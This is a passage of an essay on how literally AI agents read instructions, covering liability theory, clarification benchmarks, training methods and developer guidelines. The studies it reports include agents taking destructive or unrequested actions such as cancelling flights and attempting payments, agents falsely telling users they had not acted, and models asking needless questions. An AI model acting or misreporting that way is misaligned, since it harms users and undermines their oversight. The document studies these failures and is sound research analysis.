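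But a system can infer or ask whether a user wants to be taken literally. A typed command with exact file names suggests that they do, unlike a casual sentence. Someone who switches on a literal mode, knowing what it does, has accepted the same terms as someone running the delete script and should bear the same risks. The objection is a weak defense for a developer who encourages people to talk to a product as they would to a colleague.

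A system might also override a choice the user really made, which is more worrying. The robot Milli and colleagues describe disobeys whenever it estimates that another action would serve the human better, even if her order was clear. Their example is a self-driving car that should hand control to its owner in the snow but not to a child who switches to manual by accident. Few people would object to refusing the child, but it would be harder to justify overriding an adult who orders the car to take the slow road home.

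In their model, only the outcome has value, so getting one's own way counts for nothing unless someone adds it to the things the human cares about. Without that addition, correcting a slip of the tongue and overruling a foolish decision are the same operation. The law distinguishes the two, as Mrs Philipp's case shows, and anyone arguing from ability should too. That argument supports a duty to find out what an unclear instruction means, and perhaps to query an evident mistake, but not a duty to improve on what the user clearly wants.

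Correctly guessing what a user wants doesn't give an agent authority to do it. An agent asked to tidy one folder might rightly infer that the user would love to have the Documents folder tidied too, but the user hasn't asked for that. Kolt (2026) applies agency law to AI agents and lists discretionary authority among the main problems they raise.

This suggests that a system should treat an inference about what the user wants differently depending on whether it narrows or widens the instruction. A system that infers the user wants to keep the thesis has good reason to do less than the words allow, or to ask. But if it infers that the user wants more than the words cover, it should usually only ask. Without this distinction, a rule against literal compliance would encourage systems to overreach.

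Even the user's permission may not be enough, because others have rights too. According to PYMNTS, a news site about payments, a US federal court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. Users had directed the agent to log into their Amazon accounts and buy things. The court found that Amazon had not authorised this and that the users' consent could not replace Amazon's, so understanding the users perfectly would not have avoided the problem.

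### The responsibility gap

Even if an emptied desktop is the system's fault, the system cannot owe anyone an apology or a payment. "Fault" here must mean a defect, as in a faulty latch, and a person or company must have the duty to prevent it. Matthias doubts that this duty can justly fall on the developer.

Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The building's users did nothing wrong. The manufacturer built the lift to adapt and could not have predicted how it would behave that day. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, because responsibility requires control and nobody had enough of it. He calls this the responsibility gap, and argues that it will widen as people use more learning machines, because these machines must make mistakes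 while they learn.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also associates the philosopher Robert Sparrow with this view. Agents give it some new support. A user who asks for an email draft can read it before sending it. But when a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference, the agent may search several airlines, compare prices and pay without further input. Yao observes that neither the user nor the developer may be able to follow what happened between the request and the payment.

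One of Matthias's own examples suggests a reply. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no senior pathologist, and its programmer designed it to diagnose cancer in doubtful cases because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed tumour. The programmer can't predict which patient will get a wrong result, but chose which kind of mistake the program would tend to make. The developer of a desktop agent has the same choice. Developers can't know which file the agent will misjudge, but they can make it ask too often rather than delete too much, and have it move doubtful files to the trash.

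Matthias says that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for one. He does concede that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without adequate warnings. His point about statistics holds when the question is who to blame for a particular half-hour wait. But a developer that knows its agent wrongly deletes one file in 10,000 knows enough to decide whether to add a precaution. It can deserve blame for that decision even if it didn't foresee that the agent would delete a particular person's thesis.

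The responsibility gap is also narrower than it sounds, because it mostly concerns blame. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, but under Europe's new product liability law a developer can owe compensation without being at fault.

A gap in responsibility may remain. Suppose the developer tested the agent thoroughly and made it ask about doubtful files and move the rest to the trash, but it still destroyed a thesis through a misreading nobody could have expected. It would be unfair to blame the developer, and no fairer to blame the user just for being the only other person involved. Matthias compares such cases to a remote-controlled Mars vehicle falling into a hole during a sandstorm, where nobody is at fault and society shares the cost.

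### Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply?

Economists have a way of assigning losses that does not depend on blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defines as the party that can prevent or reduce the harm at the lowest cost. Making that party pay gives it a reason to take precautions so that others don't have to. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that the law should focus on defects in AI products. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, quotes her as saying that courts would ask whether the user or the developer is "in the best position to mitigate or prevent harms".

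Suppose a user gives an agent 100 tasks. Spelling out every detail would take 2 minutes a task, or 200 minutes. Only 10 of the tasks are unclear, but the user can't easily tell which. If the agent recognises all 10 and asks about each, at half a minute a question, the user spends 5 minutes. Preventing misunderstandings this way takes far less time than spelling everything out, so it is sensible for the user to write short instructions.

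If the agent misses 4 of the 10 unclear instructions and each miss takes an hour to repair, the six questions take 3 minutes and the four repairs take 240, for a total of 243. Spelling everything out would have taken the user 200 minutes, so the user could now avoid the misunderstandings in less time than the agent. With three misses, the total would be 183.5 minutes, and the agent could again avoid them in less time. Responsibility on this view can therefore depend on whether a model catches six or seven of ten unclear instructions.

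The result depends on other assumptions too. If the user's detailed instructions still caused two misunderstandings, the user's total would be 320 minutes, and the agent's side would take less time even with four misses. An agent that asked about all 100 tasks would take up 50 minutes, less than both 200 and 243. But that assumes the user would answer the last question as carefully as the first, and Anthropic's testers did not do that with permission prompts.

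A mixed arrangement may take the least time. Spelling out only the 20 tasks with the most at stake would take the user 40 minutes. If this prevented three of the four misses and the agent still asked its six questions, the total, including one repair, would be 103 minutes. People do roughly this with a new assistant when they explain the important jobs and leave the rest to common sense.

So far the example has treated the agent's four misses as fixed, but the developer might be able to reduce them. *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a manufacturer changes a design once, whereas without the change every user has to be careful every time. Suppose $1 million of engineering would cut the misses from four to one. That would save 178.5 minutes per 100 tasks, worth about $89 at $30 an hour. The work would pay for itself after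 about 1.1 million tasks, which a popular agent could reach quickly. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues more generally that developers are usually best placed to prevent harm, because they choose the training data and the safeguards and can spread the cost through their prices.

Under the same test, responsibility can fall on someone else. The Cato Institute argues that a securities firm using a general-purpose model is more likely than the model's developer to be the cheapest avoider of breaches of securities law, because the firm has a compliance team. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks that for financial and legal AI the cheapest avoider may well be either the developer or the adviser. When the user knows something important that the agent could not find out, such as that a client hates a certain font, the user is surely the cheapest avoider, since telling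 the agent takes only a few words.

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, objects that the test tends to pick the most visible human, such as the doctor or driver present when the harm happened, although that person often has little control over the system. He would put liability on whoever is best placed to observe and manage the risk across all users. Despite the paper's title, this proposal builds on Calabresi's own work. In the 1970s, Calabresi and Hirschoff refined the test to pick the party best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them and to act on the result.

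The user in the example fails that test even with four misses, because spending 200 minutes spelling everything out makes sense only for someone who knows that the agent overlooks four in ten unclear instructions. The developer can measure that rate across thousands of users, but one person with 100 tasks would learn it mainly by losing files.

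## Do language models notice unclear instructions, and do they ask?

Language models can often tell that a request is unclear when asked to check, but they seldom raise the problem with the user unprompted. In a July 2026 test of 17 models, the best one both carried out a sound task and held back on a flawed version of it only about 60% of the time. Special training makes small models ask far more often, but it also leads them to ask unnecessary questions. The argument from ability depends on results like these because it assumes that a general AI system can often tell what the user meant or that it is unsure.

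### Recognising an ambiguity and answering anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how ten models judge ambiguous questions with how they answer them. It used 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that labels each question as ambiguous or clear, and 575 of them were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because the answer differs for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

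In one test the models simply had to answer. In another they had to say whether the question was ambiguous. A separate model then read the answers from the first test and recorded which ones contained a clarifying question. These are the results for six of the ten models:

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
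| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Apart from GPT-4, which treated nearly everything as clear, all the models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. None of them asked about more than 5%.

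This gap matters for responsibility because if a model detects the second meaning and answers anyway, an injured user would find it easier to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. The model already has the ability it needs, so its developer only has to change what it does next. A model that never detects the second meaning is much like the one-line delete script, and its developer could fix that only by making it more capable.

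But the middle column of the table weakens the claim that the models recognised the ambiguity. GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, so much of its 80% may reflect a tendency to call any question ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two kinds. The instructions for the second test also gave the models a strong hint by listing the signs of an ambiguous question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet provide the strongest evidence of a real gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it, since each flagged ambiguous questions about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones and almost never asked.

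Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and the share of these questions that GPT-4o flagged fell from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether it has several. An agent that finds plausible files to delete in a folder may make the same mistake, though Su and Cardie didn't test this.

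Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people rate as helpful, which does little to reward a model for expressing uncertainty. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. They also found that, compared with people, models rarely explained an ambiguity by pointing to missing scope, such as whether a question about fighting in the First World War means a continent or a single battle. "Clean up my desktop" is unclear mainly because it leaves out the scope.

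### Asked, assumed or unaware

All ten of those models are now old. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, along with two smaller systems. All three worked as deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations.

Wen and colleagues studied what people leave out of their queries by collecting two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent. They compared the first and final versions of 203 queries, and 176 of the final versions included something the first had lacked. The first version had omitted the scope in 45% of those cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. They then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three existing benchmarks.

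They sorted the agents' responses into three groups. The agent asked the user, or it stated an assumption and carried on, or it showed no sign of having noticed, which they call "unaware". With every removable detail gone, the results across the three benchmarks were:

| Agent | Asked | Assumed | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
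| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification more often when more information was missing. On one benchmark, it did so for 1.7% of the questions that lacked only their scope, 9.5% of those with vague terms and 18.1% of those with everything removed. This is a real improvement on the older models, but GPT-5.4 still usually went ahead without asking.

The label "unaware" is stronger than the method can support. A model sorted the agents using their recorded reasoning and final reports, and its labels closely matched the researchers' on a sample. But an agent may have been able to recognise the gap and written nothing about it, like Su and Cardie's models when they simply answered. The group probably includes both agents that missed the problem and agents that could have named it if asked.

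The omissions made the reports much less useful. On the benchmark with the largest losses, scores fell by 60–65% when all the details were removed. Some loss was inevitable because the scoring rewarded coverage of details the agents never saw. The citations stayed about as accurate as before. One question was originally about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, the report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. A user who receives a well-sourced report on the wrong subject has little reason to suspect the mistake, particularly if they asked because they didn't know the field.

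In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports whose agents showed no awareness that the question was unclear. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents state assumptions when the question is especially unclear, and a guess is most likely to be wrong in those cases, so stating the assumption probably does no harm itself. It at least lets the reader see which question the report answers. If an agent is deleting files, though, a stated assumption is useful only if the user reads it before the deletion.

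### Should the agent act at all?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested agents that can send emails, delete files and make payments in simulated environments. They wrote a program that generated 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single respect that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous action or contradictory records, so the agent should abstain by refusing or asking for clarification.

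An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both halves right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. This makes the test much harder to pass by habit than one that simply counts how often a model asks.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, a statistical tie. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%, and the average over all 17 models was 45.7%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the sound tasks and correctly abstained on 59.1% of the others. On the pairs with an ambiguous action, which are closest to literal compliance, Opus 4.7 scored 50%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each scored 33%. Each kind of problem had only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried every task once, so small differences on any one kind mean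 little.

More capable models were not reliably more restrained. Gemini 3 Flash completed 92% of the sound tasks but abstained on only 44% of the others. Newer Claude models were 13 percentage points better at abstaining than their predecessors, and newer Gemini models were 22 points better. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at abstaining. If restraint does not automatically improve with general ability, developers can't just wait for the next model to fix the problem, and it becomes harder to describe a lack of restraint as a limit of the technology.

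About half the pairs contained requests to change something, and the rest contained only requests for information. Although mistakes can do more harm when a task involves a change, the models abstained correctly slightly less often on those tasks (58.5%) than on the others (61.8%).

Some agents acted before they objected. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer they should have withheld, and it failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money. In 115 runs, 2.6% of those in which the agent should have abstained, it took the critical action and then told the user it hadn't. This is worse than an open mistake, because a user who believes the message has no reason to try to reverse the damage.

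Some problems appeared only during the task, such as when a file's date differed from the one in the official register. In 74% of these failures, one of the agent's tools had already returned the information that revealed the problem, and the agent went ahead anyway. The agent may not always have recognised what the information meant, but sometimes it stated the problem explicitly. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label that marked a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.

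*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports similar behaviour in DevOps, the work of deploying software and keeping it running. Five combinations of agent and model received harmless but underspecified instructions. In 56–68% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed something the user had not meant it to change, or did something broader or more destructive than the user intended. These percentages exclude runs in which the agent held back, so they are not overall failure rates.

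These two studies and Wen and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence about recent commercial models. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to the frontier in mid-2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. None of the experiments in this section tested the newer models, and it is hard to predict how they would do because results across generations have been mixed.

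### Longer conversations and poor questions

Most of these tests measure how a model responds to a single instruction. Real users often reveal what they want over many messages, and some are vague or contradict themselves. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) covers this with 6,120 multi-turn conversations and six types of simulated user. All ten models it tested tended to ask for clarification too rarely. How well they coped also depended on how far the conversation had gone, the type of ambiguity and the type of user. A developer who has tested only the first message therefore doesn't know how the agent will behave at the twentieth, when it may be halfway through reorganising a folder.

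Models that do ask may not ask good questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gave models programming tasks with ambiguous requirements and checked whether their questions brought out the missing points. Even advanced models asked poor questions, and their code was much worse than when they had the complete requirements. Models that reason at length before answering wrote better code from complete requirements but did not ask substantially better questions, possibly because they try to work out the answer alone when a short question would settle it.

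### How CIGAsk trains a model to ask

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure does not work well, at least with small models. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried a prompt that let a model choose between asking and answering. The model asked for clarification on about 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random. After training on examples of good conversations, it never asked. Their method, CIGAsk, adds reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that scored higher.

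In one of their examples, a user looks at a company's accounts and asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", a figure used for tax. The table gives amounts for both 2018 and 2019, and the user means the amount at the end of 2019.

The model being trained makes five attempts at this question. In each, it can ask the user up to three questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the correct year. The model's answer receives a score between 0 and 1 based on how closely its words match the correct answer.

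Each clarifying question earns a separate score for the information it brought in. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, estimates how likely the correct answer is, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed:

information gain = log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply)

Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 20% without the user's reply. The model asks which period the user means, the user says the end of 2019, and the probability rises to 80%. The gain is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question scores about 0.42. If the model instead asks for "more context" and the user repeats the request, the probability hardly changes and the question scores almost nothing. If a reply lowers the probability, the score is negative. Limits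 on the gain in both directions stop one question from dominating the training.

This score can teach a model how to ask, but it has no effect on an attempt in which the model never asks. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus or penalty at the end of each attempt, using labels that say whether the original question was ambiguous:

| | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
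| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

A model gets no bonus for correctly not asking, so it cannot collect points just by never asking. Whether it asks also changes its score by 0.6 on an ambiguous question but only 0.3 on a clear one, so the training favors asking.

Finally, training compares the five attempts and makes the choices in the better ones more likely. It applies the information score to the wording of the question that received it, and the other scores to the whole attempt.

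After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions in a test on financial tables, and on about 26% of the clear ones. Its answers also matched the correct ones more closely, scoring 0.795 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.581 for the model that had only learned from examples.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each one did. Without the bonus, the model asked for clarification on only 17% of the ambiguous questions. Without the information score, it still asked on 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate. When the model in training scored its own clarifying questions, instead of the frozen copy scoring them, the standard shifted as the model changed, and it ended up asking on only 23% of the ambiguous questions.

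By choosing a few numbers for training, such as the 0.3 bonus, a developer directly sets how often the model will ask future users a question and how often it will guess. The bonus is the same whether a mistake would spoil a quiz answer or erase a thesis.

### Informative questions that change nothing

A question can reveal something about the user without helping the agent decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't help the agent choose, but asking whether the user has to arrive by a certain time might.

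CLEAT measures a question's usefulness by its effect on the result. During training, it runs a conversation forward several times from the same point. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it proceeds as it normally would. If the runs with the question score 0.9 on average and the others score 0.6, the question's value is 0.3. A small second model learns to predict these values. When the finished agent is in use, this model proposes the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

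The value of a question depends on the agent as well as the user, because an answer helps only if the agent can use it and wouldn't have guessed it correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore keep measuring the values as training goes on. When they stopped updating the predictions early, scores fell in all six tests they checked.

After training, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in IN3, a test that mixes vague instructions with complete ones. It decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all the instructions, up from 65.74% before training. A model that always asked would score 100% on the first measure but do badly on the second.

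Even when the agent asked, it did not always find out everything it needed. On IN3, it recovered about 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On another test, of questions with missing information, it cleared up every missing point in only 35% of cases, although it answered 48% correctly. Similarly, an agent could ask which folder the user means but not whether "clean up" includes deleting.

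Huang and colleagues also compared usefulness with information by using estimated information gain to choose which questions to explore in training. The agent then completed 23% of simulated airline booking tasks, compared with 35% under their own method and 27% with no guidance. It may have done worse because it spent too many of its limited turns on informative questions.

CLEAT's 85.6% and CIGAsk's 87% come from different tests and different models, so they don't show which method is better. CIGAsk requires someone to label which questions are ambiguous. CLEAT doesn't need those labels for training, but it has to replay the same conversation several times with the same user goal, which is easy with a simulated user but awkward with a real one.

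### Which missing details matter most?

Neither method identifies in advance what kind of detail is worth asking about. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this for software repairs, where automated tests can show whether the repair works. They gave a coding agent real bug reports, both in full and with some information removed. It fixed 43.8% of the bugs with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

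They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit for a result among the factors that contributed to it, by averaging how much each factor adds to different combinations of the others. Information about the error itself, such as the message the program printed when it failed, got the most credit (0.183). Guidance on how to make the repair came next (0.098), ahead of a description of what the program should do (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so this order is likely but not certain.

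In these repairs, knowing exactly what went wrong seems to have helped the agent more than knowing what the user wanted instead, which slightly weakens the case for asking as a way to learn the user's purpose. The result may be specific to debugging, where an error message can point to the faulty line and the goal is often obvious. An instruction like "clean up my desktop" is different, because much of the missing information is the user's purpose.

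A good question must also be one the user can answer. Someone who reports a fault can usually copy out the error message, but is unlikely to know the order in which the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to favour questions that ask for important details and that users can answer. The coding agent fixed 36.8% of the faults when this model asked an average of 3.0 questions, and 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1. It fixed 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% with the full reports.

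Without the reward for answerable questions, the rate dropped to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions at all. So developers don't do their share just by making the agent ask something. If an agent asks a wedding photographer which file-system flags to preserve and then deletes the client folder, its question is a poor defence.

### Needless questions

Models that ask for clarification more often when a question is ambiguous also do so more often when it is clear. CIGAsk asks about 26% of clear questions, and these are much more common than ambiguous ones, which make up about 16% of its financial dataset. Out of 1,000 questions from that dataset, the model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its interruptions would be needless.

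That is still far better than always asking, which would mean 840 needless interruptions. Always asking also made the answers worse. When the model had to ask every time, it scored 0.177 on the financial questions, compared with 0.312 when it answered at once. On two general-knowledge tests outside its training, the CIGAsk model asked about only 6% and 9% of the questions, so training had not made it ask indiscriminately.

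The results for the older models in Su and Cardie's study show why a developer can't close the gap just by having a model ask whenever it judges a question ambiguous. On the study's 1,000 questions, GPT-4o would have asked for clarification on 462 of the ambiguous ones and 263 of the clear ones. It would do worse in everyday use if most requests are clear.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, measured how bad questions affect an agent's work. They added a small separate model that could ask the user questions while an agent handled shop orders and airline bookings. Before training, this model asked about four questions per task, and the agent completed 14.9% of tasks, compared with 15.4% without any questions. After training with an information score similar to CIGAsk's, the model asked about 1.3 questions per task, and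 the agent completed 17.8%. When they instead rewarded questions that another model rated as good, the agent completed only 13.2%. Across five agents, their trained model raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task.

Needless questions probably also make users less attentive, as permission prompts seem to have done with Anthropic's testers. A developer can therefore reasonably say that an agent that asks too often is less safe as well as more annoying. This justifies asking less about trivial matters, such as the choice of a font, but not treating permanent deletions the same way. The *AGENTABSTAIN* results suggest that the models did not distinguish between the two kinds of decision.

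### Simulated users and researchers' labels

In all the training studies, a language model played the user: GPT-4o for CIGAsk, a larger Qwen model for CLEAT and GPT-5 for the software repairs. GPT-5 had only the full fault report, so it could not answer every question. Deng and colleagues had to make their simulated user less helpful, because if it had revealed the goal in reply to any vague question, the model could have earned a high score without learning to ask good ones. Still, simulated users reply immediately, however many questions they get. Real people might answer fewer questions, and answer them less well, so the gains from asking could be smaller in practice.

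Researchers or annotators also decided which requests counted as unclear, and their labels don't always match what the user needed. Wen and colleagues changed a question about treating zeolite, a mineral, with sodium hydroxide so that it mentioned only "a mineral adsorbent" and "a base". The agent covered zeolite and sodium hydroxide anyway, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. The changed question was underspecified, but asking about it would have gained the user nothing. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on such labels learns the annotators' idea of ambiguity and may work less well for people who phrase their requests differently. A user would therefore need more than a benchmark's "unclear" label to show that an agent should have asked.

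Few of the experiments involve actions that a user could not reverse. The worst outcome is a wrong answer in Su and Cardie's test and in CIGAsk, and an unhelpful report in the test by Wen and colleagues. *AGENTABSTAIN* includes deletions and payments, but only in simulated environments.

Simulated users also don't forget which files they have, a mistake that causes much of the trouble on a real desktop. A simulated user whose hidden goal includes keeping the thesis will say so whenever the agent asks whether to delete everything. A real user who has forgotten the thesis is there may well answer yes, unless the question names the file.

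## How literally do developers want their models to read instructions?

Developers want their models to follow what the user meant, but they don't promise that the models will. OpenAI and Anthropic both instruct their models, in published rules, to look past the literal wording of a request. Anthropic also warns in its customer guides that some Claude models take wording literally, and advises people to spell out what they want. If an agent empties a user's desktop, the user can therefore cite the rules, but the developer can reply that it warned customers in its guides.

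### OpenAI's rule on letter and spirit

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. If the intent is unclear, a model should make a safe guess, state its assumptions or ask a clarifying question. A model acting as an agent should lean towards caution and limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. It should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and not bother them with trivial questions.

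If a user seems to have made a slip, such as leaving out a "not", the model should check what they meant before doing anything with serious consequences. Courts expect much the same of a bank when a customer asks to stop a cheque but gives a number that doesn't match the other details.

OpenAI also says that a model can use its guesses about intent to interpret an instruction, but not to give itself a new one. The model must never pursue goals in ways that are not "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user is having trouble with a peer, for example, the model can suggest how to approach that person but must not send a message itself.

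A separate rule forbids the model from having its own objectives, such as selling upgrades, avoiding shutdown or enforcing the law. The models that read "some" as "one" for their own ends would probably have broken it. OpenAI gives all these rules its highest level of authority, so companies that build products on its models cannot override them.

### Agreeing on the limits first

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company added two rules for agents in September 2025. Under the first, an agent and its user must share a "scope of autonomy", much as a consultant and a client agree on a scope of work. The scope defines which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (including the time, money and access it may use) and when it must stop and ask.

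In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to book everything for a business trip to London. The model first proposes non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks if that sounds right. The user had mentioned neither a budget nor non-stop flights, so the question lets them correct the model's guesses before it books anything. A product's design can also set the scope. Someone who selects "auto-apply code" in a coding app has agreed that edits will appear in their code.

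The agent may not go beyond the agreed scope, even when that would be in the user's interest, and has to ask for a wider one. OpenAI also wants a structured record of each scope, with fields such as the tools allowed and the maximum cost. In a dispute, that record would show what the user agreed to much more clearly than a request like "clean up my desktop". It would weaken the case of a user who had approved "delete everything older than a year", or of a developer whose agent also deleted newer files.

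The second rule requires agents to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI illustrates it with a user who asks an agent to clean up their email by unsubscribing from newsletters they don't read and deleting "old promotional emails from the last 6 months". A compliant agent offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them, then asks if that is acceptable. An agent that starts unsubscribing and deleting immediately violates the rule.

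This demands more of an agent than English law demanded of Barclays. The user explicitly asked for the emails to be deleted, and OpenAI still wants the agent to propose something milder. The request is also ambiguous. "Old" emails "from the last 6 months" could mean promotions that arrived during the past six months or everything older than that. An agent that follows the words literally will delete last week's discount code and keep ten years of expired ones. Neither of OpenAI's sample replies mentions this ambiguity, but archiving the emails instead of deleting them would make either misreading easy to reverse.

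### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, starting with "faithfulness to human intent". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says the new text requires models to understand intent instead of just following instructions literally. It adds that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully meet the new rules.

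The revision also has a subsection called "consider context carefully", which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want. Users could then be entitled to expect more from a model. For example, if an agent remembers from last month's conversations that its user is writing a thesis, deleting the thesis would be even harder to excuse.

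Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that the guidance on side effects also changed, so the email example illustrates the 2025 rule and may not reflect the current one. But the newsletter writer Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in both philosophy and practice.

### Claude's constitution

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and gives an example of each mistake. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one may be too literal. Someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a different argument, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

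The constitution separates what a person is asking for right now from the person's final goals and from background standards they might never think to mention. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug wants that bug fixed. The programmer's final goal is presumably a working program, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. A background standard might be that the program stays in the same programming language.

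In the desktop example, the user's immediate desire is a tidier screen, the final goal may be to get on with some work, and one background standard is surely that the work still exists afterwards. Deleting everything satisfies only the immediate desire. The three layers also explain why not saying "don't delete my thesis" is weak evidence that the user was careless, since people leave background standards unstated when they expect everyone to share them.

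### What Anthropic tells its customers

Three months after publishing the constitution, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, warning that it "takes the instructions literally" and advising users to re-tune their prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes the next version in much the same way. If a customer asks for a change to one item, the model won't make the same change to similar items, and it won't guess at requests the customer left out. Anthropic advises customers who want a format throughout a document to ask for it in "every section, not just the first one".

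This is hard to reconcile with the constitution. Someone who asks for a change to a report's first heading may well want the other headings to match, and a good human assistant would at least ask.

*Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's general guide to current Claude models, contains a better-known warning. If a user asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even though the user may have wanted it to make them. Anthropic recommends "Change this function" instead. Taken alone, this problem is mild, because "suggest" usually means suggest and the user can correct Claude with one more message. An agent that edited someone's code when they only wanted advice would be overreaching, as the agents in Lim and Neo's test did when they answered "how" questions by making changes.

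The same guide offers customers two opposite paragraphs for the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before any user types anything. One tells Claude to work out the most useful likely action when the user's intent is unclear, and to proceed with it. The other tells Claude to stick to information and recommendations until the user explicitly asks for a change. Employees at two companies could type the same sentence into the same model and get different results. They may not know why, since users often can't see these instructions, as OpenAI notes about its own products. In such cases the deployer has decided how literally the system takes users' instructions, and it is hard to blame an employee for not knowing what the deployer chose.

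Anthropic's advice also changes from one model to the next:

| Model | What Anthropic warns about | What it tells customers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | May delete files or affect shared systems without asking | Add an instruction to confirm risky actions |
| Opus 4.7 | Takes instructions literally | Re-tune existing prompts |
| Opus 4.8 | Does not extend instructions or infer unstated requests | State how widely an instruction applies |
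| Fable 5 | Occasionally takes actions nobody requested | State boundaries, and give the reason for a request |
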